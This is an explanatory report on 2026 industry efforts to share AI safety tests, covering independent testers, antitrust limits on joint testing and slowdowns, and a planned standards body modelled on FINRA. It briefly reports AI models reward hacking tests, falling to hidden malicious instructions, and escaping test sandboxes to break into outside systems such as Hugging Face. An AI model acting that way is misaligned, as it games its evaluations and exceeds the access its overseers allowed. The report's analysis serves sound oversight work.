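| Agreement discussed by the two companies, 2026 | Released | API, with a promise not to keep data | No announced agreement |
| Musk's proposal, 2026 | Unreleased | API for a week or two | Rivals had not agreed by September |
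| OpenAI's independent assessors, 2026 | Includes some unreleased | Internal systems, data and staff, as each task requires | Agreements signed |

An independent tester can also compare companies without requiring them to trust each other. Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, publishes a tracker of risks in models from many developers. One risk it measures is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives rates across 25 scenarios, from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

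Gray Swan says it pays for these public assessments itself and controls the conclusions. It has also developed 12 safety tests with Nvidia, which makes its own models. So far there is no obvious favouritism, since an Nvidia model came last in a test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in other material, with a 94.3% chance of being compromised.

Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* found in November 2026 that most testing nevertheless stays inside the companies. By then, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own standards body, which they hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

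When several developers hire the same contractor, one mistake by that contractor can affect them all. In 2026, Meta blamed a test incident on a misconfiguration by its contractor Irregular, and Google's Gemini reportedly entered three companies' systems during another test that involved Irregular. The two incidents may have had different causes. A test of hacking ability is safe only if the model cannot reach real computers, and a contractor that reuses a faulty set-up can let every client's model reach outside systems. Developers that share a contractor should therefore check the isolation themselves before a test begins, and contractors should tell all their clients when a test goes wrong.

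## Competition law and the objection that safety cooperation protects incumbents

Developers that share a safety test usually sell competing products, and competition law (antitrust law in the US) limits what competitors may agree on. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to relax the rules for some safety work, and a smaller rival accused the leading developers of forming a cartel. Much of the argument was about slowing AI development, which carries far more legal risk than sharing a test.

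### What competitors may not agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Almost every contract restrains someone, so courts apply the law only to unreasonable restraints. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for AI companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains the two ways courts decide whether a restraint is unreasonable. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up markets, rig bids or restrict output, are illegal per se, which means that courts do not consider their effects. Courts judge other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

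Safety arguments have a limited role in this weighing. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics forbade competitive bidding. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was harmful. AI developers can still argue that a joint test gives customers better products, but they will struggle to argue that less competition makes customers safer.

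Competitors may exchange information, but courts consider how current and private it is and how the companies use it. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a July ruling that revived a claim against casino hotels in Atlantic City. The hotels had allegedly fed current, non-public prices and occupancy figures into shared software that recommended room rates. Another appeals court had rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas hotels in 2025. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), both rulings depended on whether the software pooled competitors' private data. For an AI developer, the equivalent of an occupancy figure might be a planned release date or a training budget.

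Competitors can also write technical standards together, usually under the rule of reason, but they may not use the process to shut someone out. In 1988, the Supreme Court refused antitrust immunity to makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, who had packed a fire safety association's meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of its code.

### Sharing a test set

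Suppose three developers share the 100-question laboratory troubleshooting test. Each runs it on its own models and decides alone what to do about the score. They have not fixed a price or held back a product, and they have avoided writing two more tests. A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason and would find little harm to competition. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* concludes that existing law can accommodate joint testing that is reasonably necessary for safety, though the details of each arrangement matter.

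The developers could still run into trouble under competition law over how they share evaluations. If they also exchange the scores of unreleased models, each learns how strong its rivals' next products will be. They could avoid this by sending the scores to a neutral tester, or by waiting to exchange them until the models are on sale. The developers can jointly hire virologists to write the questions, but if they agree on the most that any of them will pay a virologist, they are fixing a price as buyers.

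They would also need a good reason to refuse a fourth developer. Security is one, since a careless recipient could leak the questions. That reason is less convincing if the members admit every large company and no small ones.

### Agreeing on a pass mark

The three developers now agree that none of them will release a model that scores above 75 unless it has a filter for biological questions. A court would probably still apply the rule of reason because this is a safety standard, but it would have more to weigh. A common threshold can weaken competition over caution, because a company that would have added the filter at 65 may now wait until 75. The filter also takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If it costs $10 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion and 20% for one that brings in $50 million.

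The commentator aicentral argues in *The "Safety" Cartel* that a company helping to set a threshold also influences when a competitor's model can pass it. The newsletter overstates how far this has gone by describing common thresholds as already binding on the leading developers. Developers that use the Virology Capabilities Test still choose their own thresholds.

That test, however, shows how a common threshold could affect competition. If developers had agreed to treat the virologists' average score as the limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight models Beam and GLM-5.2 would all have far exceeded it. OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-5.5 from its own servers, behind a filter. But users can strip the filter from a downloaded model, so the same rule could have kept Beam and GLM-5.2 off the market entirely. That may be the right outcome if the danger is real. But the companies that agreed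 on the rule would also have got rid of competitors whose models are free to download, and a court would want to know whether a milder rule could have worked.

A shared safety standard is easier to defend if the companies that set it publish the evidence for it, let outsiders take part and allow different ways of meeting it. Each company should also remain free to adopt a stricter standard.

### Agreeing to delay a release

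The riskiest agreement is one in which the three developers promise not to release any model above the mark before 1 March, so that researchers have time to improve the filters. This looks like an output restriction because it limits what the developers will offer customers. Holland & Knight warns that if a court classifies it as a bare restriction of output, it is illegal per se and the safety motive is unlikely to save it. The firm thinks developers would be in a much better position if they jointly paid for safety research and each set its own timetable.

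A company can delay its own product without any of this risk and without a competitor's consent. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short in internal tests, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

An agreement on a safety standard can be hard to distinguish from an agreement to delay. Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for coordination between developers in democratic countries. Holland & Knight suggests that this could take the form of checkpoints, where a model with a certain dangerous ability must pass checks before its developer goes further. Such a checkpoint is formally a standard, but it amounts to an agreement to stop if nobody yet knows how to pass the checks.

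### The European Union

Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits anticompetitive agreements and looser "concerted practices" between companies. Mayer Brown, writing about pricing software, notes that European enforcers can act against an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement. However, the treaty permits a restriction that is indispensable to technical progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit and substantial competition remains. Companies must judge for themselves whether they qualify for this exception.

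Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield's *AI & Antitrust* (2021), the main scholarly treatment of the subject, deals largely with EU law. It examines the proposed forms of cooperation between AI developers separately, because some create much more tension with competition law than others. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in September 2026 that she would invite the main developers to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to pace AI development, but an invitation gives them no legal protection.

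### The cybersecurity precedent

American companies faced a similar problem when they wanted to warn one another about computer attacks. On 10 April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covers technical material, such as the signatures of known attacks and the measures that stop them, but not information about prices, output, costs or business plans.

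Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts private companies from antitrust law when they exchange threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. The exemption does not cover price fixing, boycotts or exchanging plans for future competition. The Act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it through short extensions, one of which ran to 30 September 2026. The exemption applies after that date only if Congress has renewed the Act again.

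Neither text was written for AI evaluations, and they fit some evaluations much better than others. A jailbreak that gets a model to help break into computers fits best, because the Act's definition of a threat indicator includes methods of defeating a security control. A court would still have to accept that a model's trained refusals are such a control. A set of questions about hacking measures what a model can do but doesn't identify a threat to any particular system, and a virology test has nothing to do with cybersecurity.

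The reasoning of the 2014 statement also applies to test sets, which are technical material and reveal no prices. But Mondaq lists discussions of model capabilities among the riskier exchanges, along with release timing and training investment. Since scores reveal capabilities, sharing them can carry more legal risk than sharing the test questions.

### The request for a waiver

In his essay, Amodei wrote that the government need not take part in talks between developers but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Beyond sharing tests, he suggested that developers might together limit, among other things, the computing power used in training and the use of AI to improve AI, according to Holland & Knight.

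The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, responded three days later at Georgetown University. He said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought such companies wanted barriers to entry that would protect their position. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. A month earlier, he had described competition between developers of language models as "pretty ferocious", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

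OpenAI did not support Anthropic on this point. Its head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and that the three companies did not need a waiver to do so. The Indian Express, citing Bloomberg, and Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* both paraphrase him this way. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also wrote that the company saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation before it began work on giving the public confidence in AI safety.

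Lehane and Amodei may not really disagree about the law. Lehane was talking about safety discussions that had already begun, while Amodei also wanted to coordinate the pace of development.

Former officials took a similar view to Lehane's. Mondaq quotes Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Most of the antitrust experts on a panel assembled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance. The Chamber, a business lobby, does not say how many experts replied or who said what. One expert worried that officials would start to weigh competition against safety, which the engineers' case arguably forbids and which they lack the expertise to do.

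The protection a company gets depends on who grants it:

| Form of protection | Who provides it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Congress | Blocks both government and private lawsuits over the exempted conduct |
| Policy statement | Justice Department and FTC | Tells companies what the agencies intend to leave alone; a court may find it persuasive but need not follow it |
| Business review letter | Justice Department, on request | States whether the department intends to challenge one proposed arrangement |
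| Notice of a joint research venture | The companies, under a 1984 law since extended | Limits damages to actual losses instead of three times that amount |

Only Congress could fully protect the companies, since customers can sue even if the agencies approve. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the new name of Elon Musk's xAI). They claim that the companies agreed to slow down when their leaders publicly endorsed the essay, and that customers will get less for their money. The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

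The subscribers who are suing have to prove that there was an agreement, but several executives may have endorsed the same idea on the same day without agreeing to do anything. The subscribers also have to show that they lost something. Legal 500 reports that a judge recently dismissed a claim that Google's search agreements had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that they would otherwise have had better search engines. It may be just as hard to prove that a better chatbot would have existed by a certain date.

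### The charge of a cartel

Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made the incumbency objection most forcefully. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published the day after Amodei's essay, he accepts that AI is risky and needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant companies defining them. He calls this "a cartel by any other name". Evelyn Douek also used the word "cartel" for platforms that jointly remove content, but she was mainly worried about accountability to the public, while Gomez is also worried about the effect on competitors.

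Gomez takes his main example from finance. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three credit rating firms and published no criteria for others to qualify. The firms' customers were the companies whose bonds they rated. Twenty-five years later there were still only three recognised firms, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. He also cites an exemption from EU competition rules that carmakers obtained in 1985 after arguing that only they could decide who was qualified to sell and service complex, safety-critical vehicles.

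Both examples concern who may approve a product or service. They show the risk of a common pass mark, but they are weak evidence against sharing a test set, which gives nobody the power to approve a competitor's model. Cohere also has a commercial interest, because it sells AI to banks and governments and could lose business to the companies it criticises. Anthropic has a commercial interest in a waiver, which deserves the same suspicion.

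Sharing tests could help smaller developers, who can least afford to write their own, if they are given access. Reflection AI could run the Virology Capabilities Test from outside the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), but there is no public sign that outsiders can use the datasets that FMF members built for one another. If those datasets are useful, a member can build a safer product than an outsider for the same money, and Gomez's objection has some merit. The FMF could address it by licensing the datasets to any developer that meets its security requirements.

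### How much the law holds back shared tests

It is uncertain how competition law applies to this kind of cooperation. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000. They were still working on replacements in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In April the acting head of the antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, declined to comment directly on the exchanges between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic about the copying of their models, but said the division monitored such matters, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Unnamed sources had already said that doubts about competition law were limiting those exchanges.

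By September the division had a new head, Stanley Woodward, who was more encouraging. He said the government was considering updating its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI, and offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that no developer had asked for one. Companies did approach Congress and federal regulators within the next few weeks, but *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that they wanted a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

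The experts on the Chamber's panel were still calling for guidance in mid-November. The Justice Department published a memo on corporate use of AI in December, but *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes advice on internal controls and criminal misconduct, not on cooperation between competitors.

Developers have already done much of the joint safety work that they might fear antitrust law forbids. FMF members have exchanged jailbreaks and built datasets together under a 2025 information-sharing agreement that limits how they may use the material. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models. The subscribers' lawsuit is about the alleged slowdown, not this work. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests.

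Antitrust law therefore makes sharing a test slower and more expensive, mainly through lawyers' fees and rules about who may see which scores. It is a serious obstacle to a joint slowdown, and it explains the lack of common pass marks much better than it explains why developers keep their test sets private. If it were the main reason for that privacy, one would expect developers to have asked for a business review letter on a plan to share a test set, but no such request is publicly known.

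## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, 2026

In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning an industry body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), to set common rules for testing frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum does not require its members to take tests written by others, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models voluntarily. SAFA could make such testing mandatory, but its planners have not said whether it will.

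### Hassabis's proposal

The idea came from Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, in July 2026. His paper *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* calls for an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates US stockbrokers.

The body would first choose benchmarks to decide which models count as "frontier-class". Developers would submit each new frontier-class model for testing before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other serious dangers, and would check whether AI agents try to deceive people or get around their safeguards. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help where national security was involved. Submission would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, all frontier models, including foreign and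 open-weight ones, would have to pass them before release in the United States.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 March and submits it on 30 January. The testers find that the model is much better at breaking into computers than the developer had reported. The developer could still release the model on 1 March in the voluntary stage, but in the compulsory stage the developer would have to keep it off the American market until it passed.

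The length of the review is uncertain. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as at least 30 days, but Hassabis wrote "up to 30 days before release", so a developer that gave the testers two days would technically comply.

Hassabis wants the body to consult developers about the first tests and later write its own "held-out" tests, which developers would not see in advance. It would update the tests, perhaps every quarter at first, and retire those that had become too easy. This would reduce the risk of contamination, but it would be expensive. If replacing one test cost about $566,000, the estimated cost of OpenAI's GDPval, four replacements a year would cost nearly $2.3 million, or about three-quarters of the FMF's 2025 revenue. Hassabis accepts that the body would need substantial funding and expects most of it to come from industry.

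In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Companies, government and open-source developers would also have seats. This would be a large change from the FMF's board, which consists entirely of company directors.

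Hassabis had spent months discussing the plan privately with the Trump administration, other developers and European officials. Events in June strengthened his case. The government had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. OpenAI agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted, hoping to avoid the same treatment. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" and hoped to have the new body working before the end of the year.

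### From a federal plan to a private one

The administration was already considering something similar. Kahn, citing Bloomberg, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a self-regulatory body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees FINRA. Kahn explains that the SEC, though an unusual supervisor for virology tests, is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them.

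In August officials circulated a draft executive order to create such a body, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The draft had stalled by the end of the month. Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach as plans for self-regulating body reportedly*, describes the proposed body as a public-private organisation that would supervise model releases.

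Accounts of why the order stalled differ slightly. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that it did not win enough support within the administration. 李, in the Chinese-language article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, blames public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both could be true, since their opposition may be why the order lacked support. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach agreement within the industry before the government became involved.

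The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were discussing such a body before Anthropic's Dario Amodei published his essay on slowing AI development on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one with the other two and that the idea came from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). That confirmation is the firmest public evidence for the plan. The name SAFA and nearly all the details come from a report by The Information on 24 September, based on unnamed sources. The companies did not immediately comment on that report, and Stan notes that her publication had not independently verified it.

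### What SAFA would do

Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* summarises four planned functions. SAFA would:

- support outside organisations that test models before release, which Stan describes as setting standards for the tests;
- write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents;
- define how the voluntary safety commitments that developers have already made should work in practice;
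- set qualifications for the independent auditors who assess models and companies.

The third function could matter more than it seems, because each developer has its own safety framework. Two developers can both promise to add safeguards at a "high" level of biological risk but mean different levels of ability. SAFA could define the term for both.

The working group had also discussed candidates to lead SAFA. Those for chief executive included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Those for chair included former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg. According to 李, the group had not yet formally approached everyone on its lists.

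Two of the possible scientific advisers show how hard it would be to find experts without ties to the industry. Beth Barnes runs METR, which might itself need SAFA's approval as an auditor. Paul Christiano advises CAISI, the US government's testing centre, and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both know the subject well, but SAFA would need clear rules about when they should recuse themselves.

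The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By early December, no major news organisation had reported a launch. Hassabis had become chair of Google DeepMind after giving up his role running Google's AI work in August, and he planned to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

A separate agreement was moving faster than SAFA. On 3 December the White House met the companies that had signed its voluntary AI accord in September: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that they agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. Unless SAFA sets its auditor qualifications within weeks, the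 companies will choose their auditors before those qualifications exist.

### What the companies have not settled

The working group was still debating whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members believe CAISI lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly and want SAFA to run additional evaluations. CAISI has had a difficult year. Kahn reports that its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had dropped its original choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic. But if SAFA did much of the testing, the government would depend more heavily on an organisation that the developers fund. SAFA would also lack the classified knowledge that government testers can use.

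The companies also have not decided who would have to join. 李 writes that they did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many open-source developers, though any of them could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Their absence would leave a large gap, because open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and Beam already far outscore human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test.

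SAFA would choose the benchmarks used to decide which models need assessment, and any fixed threshold gives developers an incentive to score just below it. If the threshold were 80, a developer whose model scored 79 could launch it without an assessment. Hassabis expects the opposite because he thinks developers will value the prestige of the frontier label. Prestige may matter to a start-up seeking investors, but it may matter less to an established company in a hurry to launch.

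SAFA's relationship with the FMF is also unclear. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic helped found both, and the FMF already writes testing guidance and handles exchanges of jailbreaks. 李 describes SAFA as the stronger of the two, better able to enforce its standards and take part in testing. The FMF could sensibly remain a confidential channel between developers, with no threat of penalties, while SAFA set and checked standards. But a person who had worked with the FMF doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to public concern.

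The planners have not explained what would happen to a company that failed an assessment. SAFA could publish the result or withdraw its approval, but it could not keep a model off the market unless a law gave it that power. Its members could agree not to release models that failed, though such an agreement could raise problems under competition law.

### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit, funded by its members' fees, that writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms, licenses the people who work in them and resolves disputes. It also monitors trading every day for manipulation and insider dealing, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains.

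FINRA's power comes from federal law, which requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member, and an expelled firm generally has to stop doing business with the public. The SEC supervises FINRA, approves most changes to its rules and can overturn its penalties.

A brokerage that FINRA fines for cheating its customers can appeal to the SEC and then to a court, but it cannot avoid the fine by leaving FINRA without also losing its business. An AI developer that disliked a ruling by SAFA could leave and keep selling its models.

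Having so few members would make the problem worse. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so losing one usually has little effect on its budget. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic shared the cost of SAFA equally, the departure of any one of them would remove a third of its funding. Each company would have leverage even without leaving, because the others would know that it could.

| | FINRA | GIFCT | FMF | SAFA, as reported |
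|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all firms that trade for the public | Voluntary; nearly 40 companies that meet its conditions | Voluntary; six developers on the board | Undecided; Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning it |
| Funding | Members' fees | Voluntary contributions, with suggested amounts based on revenue | Member companies | Not announced; Hassabis suggested mostly industry |
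| What is shared | Common rules and licensing, and trading data that FINRA monitors | Hashes of terrorist content and alerts about attacks | Guidance, jailbreaks and other warnings, and some private datasets | Testing standards, incident reporting rules and auditor qualifications; possibly tests |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension and expulsion | None for leaving matched content online | None published | Not announced |
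| Public oversight | SEC | Officials on an advisory committee, which has no vote on the board | None | None planned at launch |

Even with these powers, many critics think FINRA has been a lenient regulator. Kahn lists several of these critics. Senator Elizabeth Warren says it favours the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Whistleblowers have accused it of doing little about problem brokers at large banks. Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, thinks its fines are so low that some large brokerages would rather pay them occasionally than spend what it takes to follow the rules.

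For example, if following a rule costs a firm $10 million a year, and breaking it leads to a $12 million fine once every four years, breaking the rule costs only $3 million a year on average. It would take a far larger fine to deter an AI developer that expected to earn hundreds of millions of dollars from an early launch.

FINRA can also designate a high-risk brokerage as "restricted", a power that resembles a warning label for dangerous models. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, found that FINRA did not apply the designation to any firm in the first year. SLCG used public records of complaints, regulatory actions and links to expelled firms to identify at least 13 brokerages that it thought should have been restricted. SLCG's clients may benefit from a harsh view of brokers, but it is still hard to explain why FINRA restricted none that year if the designation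 was meant for regular use.

### Arguments over self-regulation

Hassabis's proposal won support from people who seldom agree about AI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, endorsed it, as did Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block and Aaron Levie of the software company Box. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI.

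The July endorsements were for a plan that included federal oversight and a route to compulsory testing. SAFA, as reported in September, has neither. Some of the companies' representatives still hope to work with the government later, but the companies would run SAFA alone, so the July endorsements do not automatically apply to it.

Hassabis's main argument is that tests for frontier AI have to change as quickly as the models do. An industry-funded body could pay for scarce experts and computing power and replace a test within months, when a government agency might still be hiring staff. This is a strong reason to have developers pay for testing, but a weaker reason to let them run the testing body. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, charges drug companies fees for reviewing their products and remains a government agency.

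Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, defends independent standards on other grounds. He argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standard-setting and auditing rather than a regulator the White House controls. The dispute over CAISI's leadership gives some support to his worry about political control. But SAFA would also have to be independent of the three companies creating it, and they have not yet said how they would ensure this.

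Critics doubt that companies can police themselves. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said that "self-regulation is not viable" because most technology companies lack the capacity for it and would face conflicts of interest. Carmi Levy, an independent analyst, called Hassabis's plan self-serving. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg has also criticised it, according to Stan.

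Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who now leads research at the safety organisation LawZero, made a more specific objection. He understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards, and a precise plan for making the tests compulsory. His objection applies even more to SAFA than to the July proposal. Hassabis at least named a condition for making the tests compulsory, that they prove "effective and robust", though he did not say who would decide when they had.

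Amodei wanted a stronger regulator, a federal agency that could block a model's release from the agency's first day. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares it to the Federal Aviation Administration, which decides whether a new aircraft may fly. Anthropic is still helping to plan SAFA, probably because it sees a voluntary body as better than waiting for Congress. Kahn reaches a similar conclusion about Hassabis's plan. He doubts that FINRA is the best template but thinks it may be the closest thing to regulation that the current administration will allow.

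Testing before release also misses some of the most capable models. At a conference in India in December, Anthropic's Michael Sellitto said that developers' internal models can be weeks or even a couple of months ahead of those the public knows about, and may pose the greatest dangers. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during one of the company's own tests, so a review shortly before release would have come too late. SAFA's incident reporting rules could at least ensure that other developers learned of such an event quickly, and its auditors could examine internal models if given broad enough access.

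Kahn also raises the problem of models built abroad. A requirement that models pass tests before release in the United States would affect foreign companies that wanted American customers, and other countries might come to rely on the results, as many do with American drug approvals. But it would not affect a foreign government that built a model for its own military.

### Laws that could require outside testing

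Anthropic wants voluntary testing to become a legal duty. According to Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026), Sellitto described five measures from an essay by Amodei that companies should adopt now and governments should eventually require. They include tests by government laboratories and third parties, and evaluators who work inside companies much as supervisors do in banks. Anthropic is arranging this with METR and the consultancy Accenture.

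The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them using standardised protocols, including adversarial tests. It also allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Illinois's SB 315, the federal FRONTIER Act and a plan Australia proposed in November 2026 are other possible routes to compulsory testing or sharing.

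California's proposals would compete most directly with SAFA. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations under which the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and be able to order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that California has also enacted two relevant laws. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess models, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. If SAFA adopted different qualifications for auditors, they might need approval from both SAFA and the state.

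Compulsory testing would not necessarily lead developers to share tests. If California required five developers to hire auditors, they could choose five different firms, each with its own private questions, and the results would be no easier to compare than they are now. For comparable results, the state would also have to specify a common test, or at least a common way of running and reporting one. SAFA could write that standard, but under Newsom's recommendations the state would write it.
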